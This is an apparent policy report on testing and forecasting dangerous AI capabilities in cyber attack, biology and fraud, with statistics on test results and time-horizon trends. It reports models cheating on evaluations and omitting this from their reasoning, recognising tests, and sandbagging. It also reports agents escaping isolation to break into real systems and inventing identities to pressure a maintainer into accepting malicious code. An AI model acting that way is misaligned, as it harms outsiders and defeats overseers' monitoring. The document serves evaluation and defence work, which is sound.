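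A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the only GPT-6 Astra run that didn't finish stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range was already unable to measure further improvement on the day AISI published the first results.

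Several features made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond if the automated software raised an alarm. In a real company, 15 hours is plenty of time for someone to notice an intruder and disconnect a machine. AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation, including one that shields login secrets. The software also lacked the security updates released from September 2026 on.

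A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether the models could have got in from the internet. The next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and one inside.

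Other features make the results an underestimate. AISI regards them as the minimum the models can do, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. Real networks also contain forgotten old machines and employees who click on malicious links. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggested the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. However, most companies now rely on cloud services, and Zero Energy has none, so the test doesn't measure how a model would deal with them.

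GPT-5.6 Sol also attacked a network without defenders and still failed every time, so none of the flaws explains its failure. This makes the comparison between models more reliable than any claim about what the Astra models would do to a particular company. Haigh says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he thinks it "perhaps likely" that some British companies are protected so poorly that one of these models could break in without human help.

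In the invented ransom example, most attacks failed between the stolen password and the company's backups, which is roughly the stage Zero Energy measures. The test doesn't measure how well AI tricks an employee at the beginning or extracts the payment at the end, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The model's own success rate is still a reasonable first guess at the uplift for a complete beginner at this stage, because without AI the beginner would almost never get through. It is a poor guide to the uplift for an intelligence service, which might have got through anyway.

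Realistic tests can cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. Removing access protects outsiders, but it also prevents the model from looking up a manual or downloading a tool, which a criminal's model could do.

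### Attacks on real software

FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges that use real products instead of an imitation network. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, gives the model current software or hardware and a verifiable security goal, such as running unauthorised commands on a server. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws, and depending on the challenge, the model may have to discover an unknown vulnerability, called a zero-day. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

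| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The zeros in the last row therefore don't establish a safety margin, because nobody can tell from the table whether the next model will solve none of the elite challenges or a third of them.

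The solved challenges also differ greatly in how much harm they could do to a victim. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program. An attacker who could reach such a database over the network could use the flaw to run commands and read the data. The model's attack on a common browser worked only because Irregular had disabled the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to alter or delete them. The database flaw is by far the most useful of the three to a criminal. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the parties concerned.

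Irregular carried out the tests together with OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how capable its models look. But AISI's range is consistent with the results, as is a separate Irregular test of long, multi-stage operations, in which average success rose from 27% to 59%.

One of Irregular's results fills a gap left by Zero Energy. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It succeeded at evasion, which means avoiding detection, 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is the most important skill against a security team, and it had hardly improved between these two models, even though they were very far apart on Zero Energy. The result is only suggestive because there were just 22 short tasks in total, but it supports Haigh's caution about defended networks. It also gives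 companies a reason to pay for staff to monitor security alarms.

Some sceptics object to high scores on the grounds that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, according to a review of the evidence on Mythos by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They are right that a test score is not a forecast of harm, because attackers need time to adopt a tool, the public version has safeguards, and defenders can use the same model to find their own flaws. But the launch of GPT-5.5 tested all of these factors together, over a short period. We can't infer from it what would happen if a model of the same ability had no safeguards, as in AISI's tests or when someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills like those of the Astra models during 2027.

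### Biology

In biology, good answers are further from a successful attack, because somebody still has to do the work by hand. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists usually learn to solve such problems through experience. Virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, answered 44% correctly.

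Beginners can also do well with a model's help, at least on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't always know what to ask or when to trust the answer.

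In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

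Four successes against five are far too few to show whether AI helps. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success much rarer and also with AI making it nearly three times as common. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times out of four. Detecting it in four trials out of five would take roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

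Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have more than doubled the chance of success, or reduced it by about a quarter, perhaps by giving confident but bad advice.

The width of the interval matters even more when several tasks have to succeed in a row. If an attack needed three such tasks and AI had the same effect on each, an uplift of 1.4 per task would multiply the attack's chance of success by 2.7, and the ends of the interval would become 0.4 and 18. (An increase as large as 18-fold is possible only if success is rare to begin with, since no chance can exceed 100%.) The trial's result, four people against five, shows no sign of such an accumulation but can't exclude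 it. The trial therefore neither proves that chatbots are harmless in biology nor establishes an uplift of 1.4.

The DSIT announcement makes the more definite claim that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. But it gives no figures for how many succeeded or how a comparison group fared, so the randomised trial deserves more weight as evidence about uplift.

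The trial's main weakness is now its age. The participants used models from mid-2025, and several generations have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best evidence on hands-on uplift therefore comes from models that few people would still choose to use, while the tests on current models measure knowledge rather than hands-on uplift. An obvious way for a government to get a clearer answer would be to fund a larger trial with current models, which it should expect to repeat as the models change.

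### Stages and actors without a test

Question sets test parts of planning, one of the four stages of a biological attack, and Hong and colleagues tested part of another, production. No trial with people has covered obtaining restricted materials, producing an agent in quantity or releasing it, and no responsible tester could stage a release. Volunteers in a laboratory also don't have to hide what they are doing, raise money or keep a group together for months. AI might help with some of these tasks, but the only evidence comes from past attacks and expert judgement.

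Skilled attackers are also a concern. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, includes separate automated tests for two threat models, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, which are more likely to interest a well-funded team of scientists than a beginner. In October 2026 AISI reported tests of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, giving the original only to vetted scientists will do little to stop a capable attacker.

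Chemistry has received less attention. AISI has tested models' chemical abilities since at least 2024, and the finding that models outperform PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests covers chemistry as well as biology, but there appears to be no chemical counterpart to the laboratory trial. This gap is serious because knowledge may not be the main obstacle. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had trained chemists and its own production plant, but its Tokyo attack killed far fewer people than it might have, partly because the sarin was impure and the cult released it crudely. Knowledge tests can't show whether AI would have helped the cult overcome either problem.

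### Persuasion and fraud

The experiment most relevant to fraud measured persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling about fraud because donors gave up money, whereas people can change their opinion in a survey at no cost.

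Before a swindler can persuade a victim, he has to reach them and pass himself off as a bank, a relative or a lover. He then has to get the payment past the bank's checks and move the money before anyone freezes it. If AI made persuasion three times as effective and everything else stayed the same, successful frauds would also triple. But losses may not rise that much, since banks can delay more payments and people may become warier of strangers who write well.

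Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people, but measuring uplift for fraud means comparing a swindler who has AI with the same swindler without it. An unskilled swindler might gain more from AI than the study suggests, and a skilled one might gain less. Asking for a donation is also quite different from courting someone for weeks under a false name, and a model with working safeguards may refuse to do the courting.

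The experiment is more directly relevant to the number of attempts. If a machine persuades at least as well as trained professionals, a gang running romance scams no longer needs most of the people it pays to write to victims. The number of victims it can target then depends mainly on its computing budget and how many bank accounts it can find to receive the money.

There are still few tests designed specifically for crime. AISI has developed a method for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This method doesn't cover cloned voices or faked video calls, which criminals can use to impersonate a victim's relatives. AISI is examining synthetic voices separately with ElevenLabs, a company that produces them. Testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children is even harder, because a tester who gets the model to produce one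 has created an illegal image. Unless the law exempts testers, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the training data contained such images or whether the model can produce legal images that require similar skills.

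## Correcting test results before relying on them

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that fails to break into a simulated network may still have the skill to do it. It may have had bad luck, poor tools or too small a budget. Many testing errors therefore make a model look safer than it is. Others make it look more dangerous, as when it solves a problem by finding the answer online.

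### Too few runs

If a model fails all ten of its runs on a cyber range, its measured success rate is zero, but its true rate (the rate testers would see over thousands of runs) could be much higher.

To find out how much higher, call the true rate *p*. The chance of failing one run is 1 − *p*, so the chance of failing ten in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit is therefore the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

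(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

1 − *p* = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

*p* ≈ 0.31

A model that fails ten times could therefore still have a success rate of almost a third. With two successes in ten runs, the same method gives an interval from about 3% to 56%, so the model might succeed very rarely or more than half the time.

| Runs, all failures | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
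| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1% |

Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs in a test, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Perfect scores are uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Comparisons between models are even less certain. Mythos Preview improved from three successes in ten to six in ten on The Last Ones, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of at least three about a quarter of the time. The later version also succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, which the first version never finished, so a real improvement is more likely.

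More runs are often affordable. At $168 each, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost $16,800, and someone would also have to read the logs. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

A reader needs both the number of successes and the number of attempts, because "20%" could mean two out of ten or 200 out of 1,000. Knowing how the testers decided when to stop also helps, because the calculation above assumes that they fixed the number of runs in advance. A tester who stops at the first success will tend to overstate the rate.

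### Too little effort or money

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompting, further training and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes the result too low, and running the test more times will not correct it.

A test result is incomplete without a stated token budget, because the budget alone can make a large difference to the score. Anterola and colleagues treat results on The Last Ones, a cyber range from a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues, as the best public stand-in for the cyber abilities that companies' thresholds describe. Scores on that range rose by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, and they had not levelled off. With a 59% gain, a model that completes 10 of the 32 steps on the smaller budget would complete about 16 on the larger one.

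The same problem affects other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Success rates rose by up to 25% when models could use more computing power, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Tasks that would take a human expert longer required more tokens, and newer models gained the most from larger token budgets.

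A fixed cap therefore lowers the newest models' scores on the longest tasks, which are the results a planner most needs. It can also distort the trend, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. If new models gain more than old ones from a larger budget, a tester who uses the same small budget every year will underestimate how much models have improved.

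Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by running the model at several budgets. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, considers a plain score adequate if extra spending hardly changes it. If the score keeps rising with spending, the measure has to take spending into account. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it gives only a minimum for the model's ability.

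Attackers may well spend more than the testers did. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 demanded up to $500,000 from a victim. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $429, so that sum would pay for more than 1,000 runs.

Other signs of weak elicitation in the logs can include the model refusing part of the task, repeating a command that a broken tool never carries out, or running out of tokens while still making progress. Outside testers often have little time and limited access to the model, so a reader should ask what they would have tried with more time and access.

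### Improvement after release

A test measures one version of a model with one set of tools. After release, users write better instructions, connect the model to other software and have several copies work together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, prompting and tools. AISI recommended in 2024 that testers retest a model when its developer updates it or links it to new tools.

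Open-weight models need an additional test because anyone can train them further. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but didn't necessarily withstand further training. A low score on the released version is therefore poor evidence of what a capable user could turn it into. Before an open release, testers should retrain a copy on relevant material, as an attacker would, and test that copy too.

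Even a careful test becomes out of date, so a threshold needs some allowance for growth until the next one.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. It then gives nearly the same score to models with very different abilities.

AISI's set of cyber tasks reached this point in spring 2026, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, success rates without the cap would have been so high that AISI could not have reliably estimated how long a task the best models could handle.

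Saturation can also mislead a tester who compares scores at different budgets. A score that stays at 40% as spending rises suggests that the model, with those tools, has reached its limit. If the score stays at 99%, the test probably has no harder tasks left, and the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Testers need harder tasks ready before this happens, which is difficult when a range like Zero Energy takes months to build.

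### Results that are too high

If a test's questions and answers circulate online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce solutions it couldn't have worked out. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI warns that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn those tests and not the underlying skill. Scale therefore withheld the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the American testing centre. If a model does well on an old public test and much worse on new questions of similar difficulty, leaked answers are a likely reason.

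Models also cheat, which AISI defines as acting outside the permitted scope of the task. Every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

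Suppose a model is scored as solving 60% of its tasks but cheats in 14% of its runs. If every cheating run counted as a success and would otherwise have failed, its success rate without cheating would be 46%. The real correction is probably smaller, because some attempts to cheat fail and the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Testers have to check the logs to work out the correction, because asking the model is unreliable and the cheating often doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

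Cheating on a cybersecurity test can itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat, so their score would have been useless for measuring how well they could do the intended task. But the break-in was better evidence than any score that they could attack a real company.

Tasks that are easier than real work, such as attacking a network without defenders, inflate results as well. The Last Ones also starts every model from the same entry point, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker gets that far. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) acknowledges that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

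No standard factor converts test results into real-world success rates, but a planner can account for the stages of an attack that the test leaves out. Suppose a model takes over a test network in 60% of runs. If an attacker reaches the entry point 10% of the time and avoids the security team half the time, the whole attack succeeds in 3% of attempts. The 10% and 50% are guesses, and the planner should try a range of values, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that both are 100%.

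### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, so its score could be too high or too low. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Models can recognise some tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had tested in an isolated environment, worked out that it was being evaluated, partly from what it knew about AISI's work. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent also identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

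AISI is particularly concerned that an agent that can recognise a test could deliberately underperform on it (*sandbagging*). The OpenClaw experiment shows that an agent can recognise a test, but it provides no evidence that dangerous-capability scores are too low for this reason. For most published results, it is unknown whether there is an error or how large it is.

The opposite error is possible too, because a model that mistakes its surroundings for a simulation may go further than it otherwise would. In one of OpenAI's tests, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

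Testers can look for this problem by comparing the model's results on an obvious test and on a disguised version of the same task. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden large improvement may mean that it had been holding back. They can usefully search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none is weak reassurance because models often leave their cheating out of that reasoning.

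### Harm during testing

The attack on that website was one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted against real systems during tests. The tests were mostly meant to measure what the models could do, and nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

The incidents had different causes. The models that reached Hugging Face escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In the website case, the testers had told the model it had no internet access when it did. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three in which its models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. This is about one run in 47,000, but two of the organisations hadn't noticed the access until Anthropic contacted them.

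AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In late July, the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. But in several cases, only human vigilance had prevented harm.

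Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI remains unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. One agent also left messages and account details that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent. The confidence intervals above require independent runs.

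AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had introduced three controls with help from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and was able to resume most testing:

- tighter limits on internet access, which testers must now justify instead of granting by default
- monitoring during the test, so that staff or software can stop an agent before it does harm
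- a review of how AISI designs its tests and their environments, including checks that the intended solution works

Two weeks later, American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend letting agents connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. This could let a model download the tools it needs without giving it access to the rest of the internet. The agencies also recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and preparing shutdown procedures in case monitoring fails.

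Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. When such a fault is found, every customer needs to know whether it affected their results, so SC Media recommends recording the configuration of each run.

### Checklist for reading an evaluation report

If the answers to the first three questions are missing, treat a low score as inconclusive.

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards did they switch off?
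2. How many runs succeeded, out of how many, and what is the confidence interval?
3. What was the budget per run, and was the score still rising at the largest one?
4. Which tools, prompts and further training did the testers try?
5. Did the best models score close to the maximum?
6. Could the model have seen the answers, and did anyone check the logs for cheating?
7. Which parts of a real attack did the test leave out?
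8. Did the testers check whether the model recognised the test or held back?
9. What could the model reach outside the test, and who was watching?

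## Forecasting how fast capabilities will grow

Even a carefully corrected test describes one model on the day it was tested. A planner who needs a year to build a safeguard also has to know what models will be able to do a year from now. She can extend the trend in past results, ask a panel of experts or trained forecasters, or rely on officials who see evidence that others don't. Where forecasts can be checked against later events, capabilities have mostly arrived sooner than the forecasters expected.

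### Measuring a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

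METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

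In a simple version of this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability

*h* / (*h* + *t*)

If *h* is two hours, the model completes half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore two hours at 50% success but only 30 minutes at 80%, and a horizon without a success rate means very little. (Real curves can be steeper or shallower than this one.)

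Retrying after a failure may help attackers less than average success rates imply. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who retries a task like those GPT-5 always failed may keep failing.

The people METR timed were new to the systems they worked on, so the time assigned to a task is closer to what a new employee would need than an experienced one. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely in length. Forecasters therefore can't use the software horizon to predict when AI could enable a biological attack.

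The *doubling time* is the time a measured capability takes to double. To estimate it, forecasters plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Steady doubling then forms a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

METR chose this exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. Trend fitting therefore can't warn of a plateau in advance, however well the exponential fits.

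### The British cyber estimate

AISI applies the same method to its cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth.

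Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The difference matters more for longer-range plans. If the models doubled the horizon once and growth then returned to its old pace, every later milestone would arrive 4.7 months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time instead fell to three months, a milestone four doublings away would arrive about seven months early, and one eight doublings away nearly 14 months early. Results from later models can settle the question, because their distance from the old trend line would stay the same after a single jump but keep growing under a faster trend.

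The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't detect errors that affect all the models, such as wrong task lengths. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others. The token cap also affects all the models, and it probably hides some of the growth.

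The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, and the newest models solve nearly all the tasks. With so few failures, nobody can tell where the models' success rate begins to fall on longer tasks, so the same results would fit a time horizon of 15 hours or one many times longer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* discusses the same two models under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend". AI developers founded the forum, an industry body, and they have reasons to prefer a calm description. But the two readings differ less than they seem to, because a model can be on one trend and above another, depending on the test and the trend line's starting date. Growth that stays on trend is also still a concern, because the trend is a doubling every few months.

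AISI doesn't appear to have published a new doubling time since May 2026, when it reported that the two models had exceeded its trends. Its 1 December post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a rapid advance since April but gives no rate. A single network that one model always fails and the next always solves isn't enough to calculate one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That describes the data fairly, but, as with the S-curve, evidence of a slowdown might not appear until it had already begun.

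GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, which AISI had expected to outlast every model released in 2026. The model came out only about five months after Mythos Preview's first success on The Last Ones. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them.

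If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, three misses would all fall on the same side one time in four. Three misses in the same direction are therefore only weak evidence of bias, and weaker still here because the same two models broke both of the earlier trends. But a forecaster who has to keep revising in one direction should probably make the next revision larger than the latest data alone suggest.

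### METR's general series

METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, notes that only six data points supported that warning, but says METR's larger 2026 update confirmed the faster pace. The writer Dror Poleg gives doubling times from METR's results file for two periods, and AISI made its own calculation from METR's data.

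| Estimate from METR's data | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| Later fit, from Poleg | Whole series | 188 days (6.2 months) |
| Later fit, from Poleg | Since 2023 | 129 days (4.2 months) |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Recent models only | About 3.5 months |
| AISI's calculation, at 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |

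Most of the variation in growth estimates comes from the starting date. A long period includes more models but mixes in the slower growth of earlier years, while a short period follows recent growth more closely but can be shifted by one unusual model. A planner should therefore ask for estimates over at least two periods and be suspicious of a forecast that covers only one.

METR's latest values are unreliable for the same reason as AISI's. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't support measurements above 16 hours. METR also doesn't measure every important model, and has listed GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the published horizon for a given model can change.

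### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of three hours, and a certain attack becomes practical at 40 hours. (Both numbers are invented.) The number of doublings needed is

log₂(40 / 3) ≈ 3.7

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the time left. The last column assumes that weak elicitation hid half of the model's ability.

| Doubling time | Time left from 3 hours | Time left if the true horizon is 6 hours |
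|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 11 months | 8 months |

Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 means the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours a year earlier. The choice of success rate can matter almost as much. On the simple curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so waiting for 80% success at 40 hours adds two doublings, or between six and 16 months. An attacker doesn't have to wait for either date, because the model with a three-hour 50% horizon already completes a 40-hour task about 7% of the time.

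Nobody knows which doubling time will hold, so the planner can give each one a weight, meaning the probability that it turns out to be right. She should also include the possibility that growth stops before 40 hours. If the three-hour measurement dates from 1 January 2027, invented weights might give this forecast:

| Doubling time | Weight | Date of reaching 40 hours | Chance of reaching it by then |
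|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | December 2027 | 15% |
| 4 months | 25% | March 2028 | 40% |
| 4.7 months | 30% | June 2028 | 70% |
| 8 months | 20% | June 2029 | 90% |
| Growth stops first | 10% | Never | |

A weighted average of the four doubling times would have given her about five months and a single date, July 2028. A minister who saw only that date would not know about the 40% chance of reaching 40 hours by March.

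The starting point is uncertain too. Suppose the true horizon has a 50% chance of being three hours, a 25% chance of being 1.5 hours and a 25% chance of being six hours. Combining these three starting points with four doubling times gives 12 dates, each weighted by the product of its two probabilities. Adding up the weights in date order gives a 10% chance by November 2027, 56% by June 2028 and 90% by February 2030.

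The planner can compare these dates with how long each safeguard takes to build. If work begins at once, a safeguard that takes 12 months has about a one-in-six chance of being late, and one that takes 18 months is more likely than not to be late.

The weights are judgements, and two careful people could choose different ones. But if they publish their weights, a critic can see whether the disagreement is about the speed of growth, the quality of the test or the chance of a plateau.

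### Expert panels and trained forecasters

Researchers can't use a trend line to estimate how likely somebody is to release a pathogen, because there is no series of such attacks to extend. For questions like this, they ask many people separately and usually report the median answer. They often ask both subject experts and trained forecasters, who know less about the subject but have a record of accurate predictions on other questions.

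The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 trained forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. If AI had that capability but safeguards were also stronger, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median was 0.4%.

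For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, these answers amount to 300, 1,500 and 400 expected deaths a year. The experts therefore thought AI would multiply the risk by five and that safeguards could remove more than 90% of the increase.

The institute also asked when AI would match a top team of virologists, and most of the experts expected this only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, compared AI with teams of virologists, OpenAI's o3 already appeared to match a top team. The model came out in April 2025, before the study was published in July, so most of the experts seem to have been wrong by at least five years about something testers could measure at the time.

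This miss doesn't show that their risk estimates are also too low. Someone can expect AI to solve laboratory problems later than it does and still overestimate how much that helps a terrorist. The risk estimates are hard to check against events, because 20 years without such an epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% (a 94% chance) or 1.5% (a 74% chance).

The institute found the same tendency in 2026, when *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A planner should therefore give more weight to measured trends than to a panel's forecast dates when both cover the same capability. Panels are still useful for estimating the chance that someone will misuse the capability, since there is no measured trend to use instead, but they have almost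 no track record on that question.

### Forecasts by officials

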